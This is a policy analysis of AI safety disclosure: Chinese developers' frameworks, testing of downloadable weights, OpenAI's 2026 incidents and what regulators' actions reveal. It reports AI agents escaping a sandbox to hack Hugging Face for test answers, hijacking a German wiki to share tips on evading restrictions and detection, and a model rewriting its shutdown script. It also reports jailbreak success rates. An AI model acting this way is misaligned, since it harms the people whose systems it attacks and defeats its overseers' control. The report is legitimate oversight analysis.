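American companies now have a legal duty to publish frameworks and reports, and Chinese companies have no close domestic equivalent. But the law did not create the gap. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, and all twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues had published theirs before California's law took effect. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made the same promise in Seoul as the Western signatories but still had no published framework two years later. The law does make it harder for American companies to go back to secrecy.

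Chinese companies may also disclose to the state instead of the public. They file a lot with the CAC, and the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) thought Chinese rules gave companies stronger basic accountability on some indicators. These filings could explain why companies publish little about their content controls. They are less likely to explain the companies' silence on weapons and loss of control, since the CAC's standard tests do not cover those subjects in any depth.

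European developers, too, can apparently file confidentially while telling the public little. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which includes confidential filing duties, yet it came last in the 2026 index, and the institute urged it to publish a full framework.

Chinese companies also have fewer advanced chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Asia Society, 2026) cites interviewees at a Shanghai AI conference who argued that American export restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing. This is plausible for a small company running many tests, but Alibaba is far bigger than Z.ai and scored almost the same (0.87 against 0.88). A shortage of chips also doesn't prevent a company from writing a framework.

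Language affects what foreigners notice more than it affects what companies publish. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to read American discussions of AI safety every day, while no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at China's leading university. A government that relies on English sources will therefore underestimate Chinese research. Even with good translators, it would find few safety frameworks from Chinese companies.

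Commercial incentives seem more important. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, told reporters that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money. DIGITIMES reports that Chinese companies prefer discretion because officials in Beijing are alert to the threats from AI and because bad news could damage market confidence. A Chinese company that announced its model could help build a weapon might attract attention from its own regulators and sanctions from abroad.

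Chinese developers' business strategy also gives them less need for safety reports. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a US congressional commission on China, contrasts American efforts to build the strongest model with a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid adoption. The commission leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because of the chip restrictions. Either way, a company that wants its model in as many products as possible competes largely on price and convenience, and customers can download the model and test it themselves.

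The least charitable explanation is that Chinese developers worry less about catastrophe, and there is some evidence for it. The Asia Society found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. But Chinese researchers as a whole are clearly interested in safety. Concordia AI's database shows Chinese safety papers rising from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. Some of these papers study whether models can copy themselves or behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

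The most convincing explanation is that nobody with power over Chinese companies has asked them to publish this information, and they have commercial reasons not to volunteer it. DeepSeek's new policy suggests that this can change without a law. The policy appeared about a week after Concordia AI published embarrassing test results for a DeepSeek model, although DeepSeek had probably started work on a 12-page policy before then.

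### What a foreign government can learn from downloadable weights

A government with a suitable computer can download a Chinese model and examine it without the developer's permission or knowledge. It can ask the model for help with dangerous tasks, try prompts meant to bypass its safeguards, and train those safeguards away to see what the model can do without them, repeating the tests as often as it likes. An outsider without a special agreement can test a closed American model only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor the account, change the model or block access.

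CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has used this opportunity several times. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

CAISI later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models did, but it might resist jailbreaks better than the other downloadable Chinese models CAISI had evaluated. It also seemed harder to hijack through instructions hidden in the material it reads when working as an agent. Z.ai's own publications gave readers little basis for these findings.

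A government that distrusts the American agency CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, can download the model and repeat the tests. Few statements in an American system card can be checked this way. Being able to repeat the tests matters more now that CAISI has stopped publishing its reports.

CAISI cautions that anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. For a determined attacker, the model's capabilities therefore matter more than how often it refuses. Ordinary customers usually use the model through the developer's online service, which may be safer. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. A government that tested only the weights would see the 40% figure and could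 easily overstate the danger to people using the online service.

Weights also reveal little about the company that made them. A tester cannot reliably reconstruct the training data from them, or find out whether the developer tested for biological risks before release, how well it protects its computers, or whether it has had a serious accident. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* says that openness does not guarantee transparency, and lists Alibaba and DeepSeek among the ten companies that disclose no key information about their environmental impact.

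Foreign governments also cannot test the unreleased models that a company uses internally. AI Safety in China judges that China's new export controls on AI, introduced in autumn 2026, do not end the release of open weights. DeepSeek's own policy could have a larger effect. If the company trains a model that matches the best American ones and decides that the safety margin is too small, it will withhold the weights. That would be responsible, but foreign governments would lose their best source of evidence about the model that worried them most, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish an analysis to replace that evidence.

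## What did governments learn from the OpenAI incidents of 2026, and when?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki a few months earlier. Most governments learned about both incidents from public web pages. OpenAI told the European Commission privately about the Hugging Face breach, but probably only a day or so before it told the public. The Commission also has a report from OpenAI on the wiki takeover, but refuses to say when it arrived.

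### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers. The models escaped a test environment that was not meant to give them internet access, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to find them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

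Hugging Face noticed the intruder before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent and said it had informed law enforcement, but it did not yet know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. Its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and the company announced it on 21 July.

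Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the OpenAI breach. A member of the European Parliament reportedly said that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. But on 31 July, just after Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during tests, a Commission official told journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official's account is better evidence, because the Commission received the notice and members of the Parliament would not normally see it.

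The official gave no date. Since OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July and published on 21 July, it can't have told the Commission long before the public. Both statements could be true if the Commission read about the attack in Hugging Face's post of 16 July and heard from OpenAI a few days later whose agent was responsible.

It is less clear what American authorities knew. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it does not name the authorities or give dates. On 22 July, Representative Jay Obernolte said the hack showed that the federal testing body needed adequate resources. A White House official agreed that it could "certainly benefit" from more (Whitford 2026, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong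 US AI testing body*).

OpenAI's account also changed over the following weeks. OpenAI (2026) first called the model mainly responsible a "pre-release model", then said on 28 July that it was an internal prototype the company had never intended to release. That correction matters a good deal under EU law. On 26 August the company added that one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI resumed the tests.

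### The German wiki

DSEwiki is an old German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI had allowed its agents to read the site but not to write on it. The agents found a way around this and posted about 18,000 messages, sharing answers to test questions and advice on getting round their restrictions. Benton writes in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the takeover happened in May and June and that a research group called the Nightingale Collective discovered it.

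The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report." The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), an AFP story, quotes him as adding that the Commission was looking into the incident and was in close contact with the company. He also warned that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take, but he would not say when OpenAI had sent this one. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported "without undue delay", as the AI Act requires. If the report arrived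 in August, OpenAI told the regulator well before the public, but if it arrived on 5 or 6 September, the researchers may have prompted it.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* contradicts this account, reporting on 18 September that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach but not of the wiki takeover. Regnier's quoted words are stronger evidence than Euractiv's brief reference to its own earlier coverage, and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), drawing on the Belga news agency, also says he confirmed a report from OpenAI. The accounts could both be true if OpenAI sent a report that did not count as a formal notice under the Act, but the Commission has not publicly explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

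Euractiv's main story is clearer. It reports that researchers had alleged that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

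When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki takeover, it promised a framework for deciding when and how to disclose misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what developers intended). It published the framework, which was intended to speed up its reporting, on 16 September and disclosed several further cases with it. The framework could help foreign governments, particularly where the law requires no report, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it.

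| | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | Main break-in on 11–12 July | May and June |
| **Discovery** | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before 5 September |
| **Notice to authorities** | Law enforcement by 16 July; Commission apparently by 21 July | Commission by 7 September, exact date withheld |
| **Public disclosure** | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Researchers on 4 September; OpenAI on 5 September |
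| **First official comment** | US on 22 July; Commission on 31 July | Commission on 7 September |

### Did California require a report?

Nobody died or was physically injured in either incident, and neither came close to California's threshold for a catastrophe. That leaves only the law's category for models that deceive their developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides this category into three elements, all of which an incident must satisfy.

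The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. At Hugging Face, the models evaded restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may simply have used every means available to solve the task. They add that the public reports of July did not establish whether the models tried to hide what they did. Two OpenAI employees gave more detail at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concluded from their talk that concealment was not the main problem. The evidence of deception is stronger for the wiki, where agents exchanged advice on avoiding human detection.

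The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to see whether models would deceive the company or attack a real business. KQED read the law as excluding this kind of evaluation, which seems too broad. Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is arguably met, and the same reasoning probably applies to the wiki.

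The last element is the hardest to satisfy, because the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider the Hugging Face breach, with its limited financial damage, quite remote from an event that could kill dozens of people. The case for reporting it has improved a little since they wrote in July. OpenAI described the breach in August as a "warning shot" for the world, and the law lists autonomous cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe. Still, a company could reasonably conclude that breaking into one website did not meet the standard. The case for reporting the 18,000 messages on a disused wiki is even weaker.

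OpenAI therefore probably did not have to report either incident to California. It may have done so voluntarily, but a foreign government cannot check. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws probably would not have required reports either, even if they had been in force.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but thinks more work remains. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They also object that a developer must answer hard questions about deception and risk before it knows whether to file a report, even though reports are meant to help officials answer them.

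### Did the EU require a report?

European law is more demanding, but it is unclear whether it applies to models still in the laboratory. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because OpenAI was running an internal test and the model mainly responsible was unreleased.

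One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI never meant to test its models on Hugging Face. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might itself count as placing it on the market, and it intends to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

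The more persuasive reply to Küsters, at least for this incident, is that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. OpenAI could not easily describe its work on a released model as pre-release research, even if it had removed some safeguards for the test. Küsters would have a much stronger case if the internal prototype alone had escaped. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable and warns that future incidents may not be.

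The incident must also be serious, and the Hugging Face breach appears to qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice because the models compromised both companies' systems. The initial report was due by 25 July, counting the Code's five days from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack. OpenAI met the deadline if the private notice that the Commission official described contained the required information.

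The wiki takeover is harder to classify. The Next Web notes that nobody stole anything or demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. The agents arguably damaged the site owner's property, but the damage would be hard to call serious. OpenAI may have filed its report as a precaution. Euractiv believed that the company had reported only the Hugging Face breach, and suspected it of interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

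The Commission may eventually give its own answer on the research exemption. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about the summer's incidents because the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

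On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which is a different charge from failing to report. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

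### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice after the breach. The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident database, records a two-week halt to the development and testing of advanced models in August. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), described the halt more narrowly, as a pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A ministry that relied only on the database could have greatly overestimated how much work OpenAI had stopped.

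OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the longer account of the later pause. A research model gained limited internet access, and the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains them without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI probably had no duty under California or EU law to report that model's escape unless the model harmed someone. Yet OpenAI plainly considered the problem serious, because it gave up eleven days of work on its best models. Foreign governments would most want early notice of this kind of event, but the reporting laws are poorly designed to provide it.

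### What other governments could have known

Suppose a cybersecurity agency in Brazil had no special access to OpenAI or to European and American regulators, but its staff read everything public. They could have learned the following:

| Date | What they could learn | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **16 July** | An AI agent of unknown origin had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| **21 July** | OpenAI's models did it during a hacking test, with their usual filters off | OpenAI |
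| **28–29 July** | More detail on the attack; the models had also used accounts on four other services | Hugging Face's 23-page report; OpenAI's updates |
| **31 July** | The Commission had received private notice | Commission officials, through Reuters |
| **5 August** | OpenAI had removed the agents' channel for exchanging messages, and they had rebuilt it | OpenAI's conference talk |
| **26 August** | Staff had seen warning signs in May | OpenAI's technical report |
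| **4–7 September** | Agents had taken over the wiki, and the Commission had a report about it | Nightingale Collective; OpenAI; the Commission |
| **16–18 September** | There were further cases of misalignment, and OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems | OpenAI; the Commission, through Euractiv |
| **14 October** | The AI Office had demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic | The Commission, through Euronews |
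| **November** | Why OpenAI had paused its most advanced work in September | OpenAI |
| **4–6 December** | Formal EU investigations might follow | Bloomberg; the Commission |

The agency could have learned the basic facts in July without specialist sources. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) has the same date as OpenAI's announcement, and Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reported the news for Deutsche Welle a day later. The report that Fortune (2026) described as a "stapled sci-fi novel" was also free to read.

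In this case the agency probably learned more from voluntary publication than it would have from the short statement in a Californian filing. OpenAI's August account includes a dated timeline, extracts from the agents' reasoning and an analysis of the company's mistakes. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published a separate investigation the same day. But OpenAI decided when to release its account, and the agency had to wait more than a month for it. If Brazilian organisations had been at risk in the meantime, the company's direct warnings to the services its models had used would have been more useful.

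The wiki messages were on a public website throughout, so the agency could in theory have found them in May. But nobody in Brazil had reason to look at a disused German programming site, and neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office found the breakout.

A few governments had better sources. OpenAI said in September that it was working with several government agencies around the world on its disclosure framework. Britain may also have learned about one incident at first hand. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had been involved in another breach during an evaluation for the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff could presumably question the company directly.

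## What can an outsider infer from a regulator's visible actions?

A government that receives neither a public account nor a private briefing can still watch what the regulator does. If the AI Office suddenly demands documents from one company, something may have prompted it. A careful observer can learn a little about the confidential files this way, but most such actions have several possible causes, and a regulator's silence is usually weak evidence of anything.

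### How far one sign should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives how much a sign should change an outsider's estimate of the probability of a hidden problem. A sign is evidence of a problem only if it appears more often when the problem exists than when it doesn't. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

Suppose a foreign ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's latest confidential filing reports a serious failure. The AI Office then sends the same request for information to every company. It would have sent the request whatever the filing contained, so the ministry has no reason to change its 10% estimate.

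Now suppose the AI Office demands documents from that company alone, and that it makes such demands in 40% of serious cases and 2% of others. Out of 1,000 filings, 100 would report a serious failure, and 40 of those would lead to a demand. The other 900 would lead to 18 demands. A serious failure would therefore lie behind 40 of the 58 demands, or 69%:

(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.69

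If the AI Office makes no demand, the chance that a filing reports a serious failure falls only to 6.4%, because 60 of the 942 filings that led to no demand would report one. In this example, the AI Office takes no visible action in most serious cases, so its inaction is only mildly reassuring.

A real ministry would not know the 40% and 2% figures, and the AI Office has not had its formal powers long enough for anyone to estimate them from its record. The calculation is still useful because an analyst doing it has to ask how often the sign would have appeared anyway.

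### What else could explain each sign

| Visible sign | What the regulator might privately know | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Request for information** | A filing was alarming or incomplete | Routine check; the company files little voluntarily |
| **Designation as a systemic risk** | Experts found dangerous capabilities | The model's size or number of users |
| **Demand for access to a model** | The company's documents did not settle a serious question | A wish to try out new testing powers |
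| **Opened proceedings** | Evidence of a breach | Public pressure; a test case on disputed law |
| **Fine** | Proof of a breach | The breach concerned paperwork or a misleading answer |
| **Spokesperson's warning** | Unpublished incident reports | A journalist's question about public news |
| **Hiring or a special meeting** | Filings describe a new kind of risk | Earlier plans; public events |
| **Approval** | The model passed the tests | The tests do not cover the risk in question |
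| **Delay** | The model failed a test | Late application, backlog or commercial decision |
| **Silence** | Nothing serious, or something too sensitive to mention | A legal duty of confidentiality |

Actions that need a formal justification are generally better evidence than actions that don't. The AI Office can demand access to a model only for certain reasons and after consulting the member states' board, so it is unlikely to do so casually. The AI Act's panel of independent scientists must give reasons and hold a majority vote to issue an alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert can lead to information requests, an evaluation or a designation. But the criteria for designation include the number of parameters and registered users, so a foreign ministry should not assume that a newly designated model failed a safety test.

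A regulator may also request information for procedural reasons. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (July 2026), the Commission normally has five years to fine a company for a breach. Requesting information as part of an investigation restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, excluding time in court. The Commission might therefore send a request in 2030 only because time was running out. It would not have that reason in 2026, because developers' duties began in August 2025.

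An outsider may find it hard to tell whether the Commission has opened formal proceedings. The regulation does not require the Commission to announce that it has opened them, and lets it use its investigative powers beforehand. In an emergency, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. Customers would notice if a model disappeared from Europe, but they might not be able to tell whether the Commission had ordered it or the company had chosen to withdraw it.

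Hiring is weaker evidence that a regulator has received an alarming filing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* introduced Professor Abate, known for work on the safety, verification and control of AI systems, as lead scientific adviser. The appointment coincided with the start of the AI Office's powers, which explains it well enough.

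The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026. According to the European Commission, it discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. The summer's public incidents are enough to explain the discussion of lost control, but they explain the discussion of self-improvement less well, so a foreign analyst might reasonably ask whether developers had told the AI Office something about it. But researchers and companies were also discussing self-improvement publicly, which could also explain why the panel did. The panel's members have signed declarations of confidentiality.

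### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

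The public heard two days later. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the safety questions. The Commission wanted to know how developers:

- protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI;
- give outside evaluators access, and respond to safety recommendations from outside;
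- monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen would not name the recipients, confirming only that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

Accounts differ on who received which questions. Borak reported, citing a spokesman, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv links the figure of more than 30 to separate requests about copyright, and says the safety questions did not go to every provider. The accounts are compatible if the spokesman was describing all the requests together, which would also fit Mätzler's description of extra questions for a smaller group.

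If all providers of systemic-risk models had received the same safety questions, the 10% estimate would not change for any of them. But Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in very close dialogue with them. A company that received the questions might therefore have had less contact with the AI Office, without being any less safe. A company left out might have satisfied the officials or already told them about a serious problem.

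The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and says the AI Office may use formal powers if dialogue is not sufficient. A formal request is therefore some evidence that dialogue failed or never properly began, but much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

Virkkunen said the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A foreign government could identify most of the first group by checking the companies' websites. If a confirmed recipient had published its summary, the government could infer that the company probably had not answered the informal questions, which is a small piece of private information.

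The topics revealed more about the AI Office than about any company. They showed that European officials were worried about stolen models and about outside testers getting too little access. Another government could raise the same topics in its own talks with developers.

### What the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic added

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their models attacked other organisations. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen had named the two companies in an interview with a network of news agencies. She also said several Chinese firms had received binding requests, but the report did not name them.

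She was more discreet in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, where she described the requests without naming any company (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A ministry that read only that speech would have missed the names.

It was also unclear at first whether she meant new requests or the August ones. Stanciuc dates the requests to the two companies to October, and Euronews reported that the AI Office sent them after judging the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, so they were targeted demands. If the companies had been among the original recipients, their names would reveal little.

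Even so, the 69% figure does not apply here. OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced their incidents, so outsiders did not need the requests to learn that something had gone wrong. The requests did show that the documents the companies volunteered had left the AI Office with unanswered questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission was not sure it had heard about all of them.

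Analysts could easily count this evidence more than once, because an interview, a wire story and a newspaper article may all describe the same request. In the illustrative example, a demand is 20 times as likely in a serious case as in other cases. An analyst who mistook three reports of one demand for three independent signs would multiply the odds by 20 three times, raising the estimate from 10% to about 99.9% instead of 69%.

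The requests to the Chinese companies are harder to interpret. None of the major ones has signed the Code of Practice, so the AI Office probably had few documents from them and would have had good reason to write even without particular concerns about their models. The Chinese government may know more than other outsiders, because a company that keeps its records in China might have to ask it for permission to reply.

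A regulator's silence about a company is weak evidence of what it thinks or is doing, as the cases of Google and Meta show. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test. Borak lists Meta among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. Virkkunen named neither company in the October interview. The AI Office may have been satisfied with what they volunteered, started on their cases later, or written to them without telling anyone. Her omission should therefore lower a foreign government's concern about the two companies only slightly.

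### Approvals and delays in China

When the CAC adds a generative AI service to its public list, outsiders can infer that the service satisfied the officials who tested it. The inference is reasonable for content controls, because a model that often produced banned political material would be less likely to be listed than one that refused such requests.

The standard tests barely cover biological weapons, so a model that could help someone make one would be about as likely to pass as a model that couldn't. Seeing a model listed as approved should therefore barely change an outsider's estimate of this risk.

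The same reasoning applies to delays. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has serious problems with its content controls, and that approval takes more than six months for 60% of models with such problems and 30% of others. An outsider who saw approval take that long would raise their estimate to about 18%. If dangerous biological knowledge doesn't affect how long approval takes, the delay gives the outsider no evidence about whether the model has it.

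An outsider must also establish that a delay occurred. The public list gives the date of each successful filing but not of the application. The CAC published its list for September and October 2026 on 20 November, so a service that completed its filing on 1 September could have been missing from the national list for more than eleven weeks. A provincial list might have shown it sooner. Some models never appear because their developers do not offer them to the public in China. A delay to an American company's product could also reflect a trade dispute.

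A service that disappears after being listed would be more informative than one that is slow to appear, since officials would already have approved the first. But companies also withdraw products that nobody uses, and merge or rename others. An analyst would need to check whether the company had moved its customers to a new model before suspecting an official order.

### How an anonymised report can identify a company

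Foreign governments will also be able to draw inferences from California's annual incident reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must anonymise them, but so few companies file that a reader may still be able to identify a company by combining the report with public news.

Suppose only five developers could have filed, and the report records one incident, in which a developer lost control of a model between July and September. With no other information, an outsider would give each developer a 20% chance of being responsible.

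Suppose company A, one of the five, publicly announced during those months that it had paused training, and the others did not. If a developer announces a pause in 50% of quarters in which it has such an incident, and in 5% of other quarters, these facts raise the chance that the incident happened at company A from 20% to about 83%. Although the report did not name the company, a reader who checked past news coverage could make a fairly confident guess.

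OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026, but its best-known incidents probably did not meet California's definition. A foreign analyst who matched an entry in the report to the most famous pause might therefore blame OpenAI for another developer's accident.

Readers who already know about one incident can infer more from the report. If it covers two incidents at two companies, each company can subtract its own and learn that the other had one. A government that knows what one of them filed can do the same. If the report records no cases of dangerous deception, any reader can infer that no developer reported one that OES reviewed, even if the developers' names are withheld.

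Later reports will make matching easier. The lists of large developers from New York and Illinois will include most of the candidates. A company that operates in all three states may also report the same incident to each, so the incident could appear in three annual reports. If one state groups incidents by month and another by type, a reader could combine the two reports to narrow the possibilities.

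OES can reduce the risk by publishing less detail. Statistical agencies often withhold counts below a small minimum, such as five, but that rule could leave California's report almost empty. Combining several years or publishing broad ranges would preserve more information. OES also accepts incident reports from the public, and including those in the totals would make it harder to trace an incident to a developer's own filing.

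### Politics, small staffs and regulators who know they are watched

The Bayes example assumes that the AI Office acts mainly because of what it learns, but the office also has other reasons to act. Lawfare argued before the office's powers took effect that the office's choices in its first months would shape whether developers took the Code of Practice seriously. A new regulator might therefore send a stern request partly to establish its authority.

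Officials also respond to public pressure. On 11 September, a week after researchers revealed the takeover of the German wiki, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order. He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. It had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents, but Regnier's warning is weak evidence of what the confidential files contain, because he was answering a journalist's question about news that was already public.

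Diplomacy may also influence the Commission's visible actions. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for global AI rules after the US midterm elections, and that Virkkunen used the Hugging Face breach as an example of the international incidents such rules should address. The Commission therefore has a reason to publicise incidents at American companies. But it might also postpone a fine to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

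Inaction often has a more ordinary explanation. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that it had about 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A group that small could easily take weeks to answer a worrying report. The AI Office may also hesitate because it doubts its powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

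These problems affect the estimate differently. In the table below, a staff shortage halves every kind of demand, while political motives produce many more demands in cases that are not serious. The ministry again starts from 10%.

| Regulator | Demands in serious cases | Demands in other cases | Chance after a demand | Chance after no demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 40% | 2% | 69% | 6.4% |
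| **Too few staff** | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8.2% |
| **Political motives** | 40% | 20% | 18% | 7.7% |

A demand from an understaffed regulator is still strong evidence, but inaction is even weaker evidence than it would be from an adequately staffed one. Secrecy has the same effect. If the public hears about only a random half of the demands, the figures match those for an understaffed regulator. Demands from a politically motivated regulator are much weaker evidence.

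A regulator that knows foreign governments are watching can also hide its concerns on purpose. If it is worried about one company, it can send the same questions to thirty. Nothing indicates that the AI Office did this in August, but an outsider would find it hard to tell. The drawback is that the other twenty-nine companies have to answer questions that weren't urgent, and a small staff has to read the answers.

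### Does silence mean bad news?

Economists have a well-known argument that a company's silence can reveal what it is withholding. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version in 1981. Imagine ten companies whose models have safety scores from 1 to 10, one at each score. Each company can publish its score at no cost but cannot lie about it. If none of them publishes, customers assume that each has the average score, 5.5, so the companies scoring 6 to 10 publish. The remaining companies average 3, so those scoring 4 and 5 publish as well. This continues until only the company with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can correctly infer its score from its silence.

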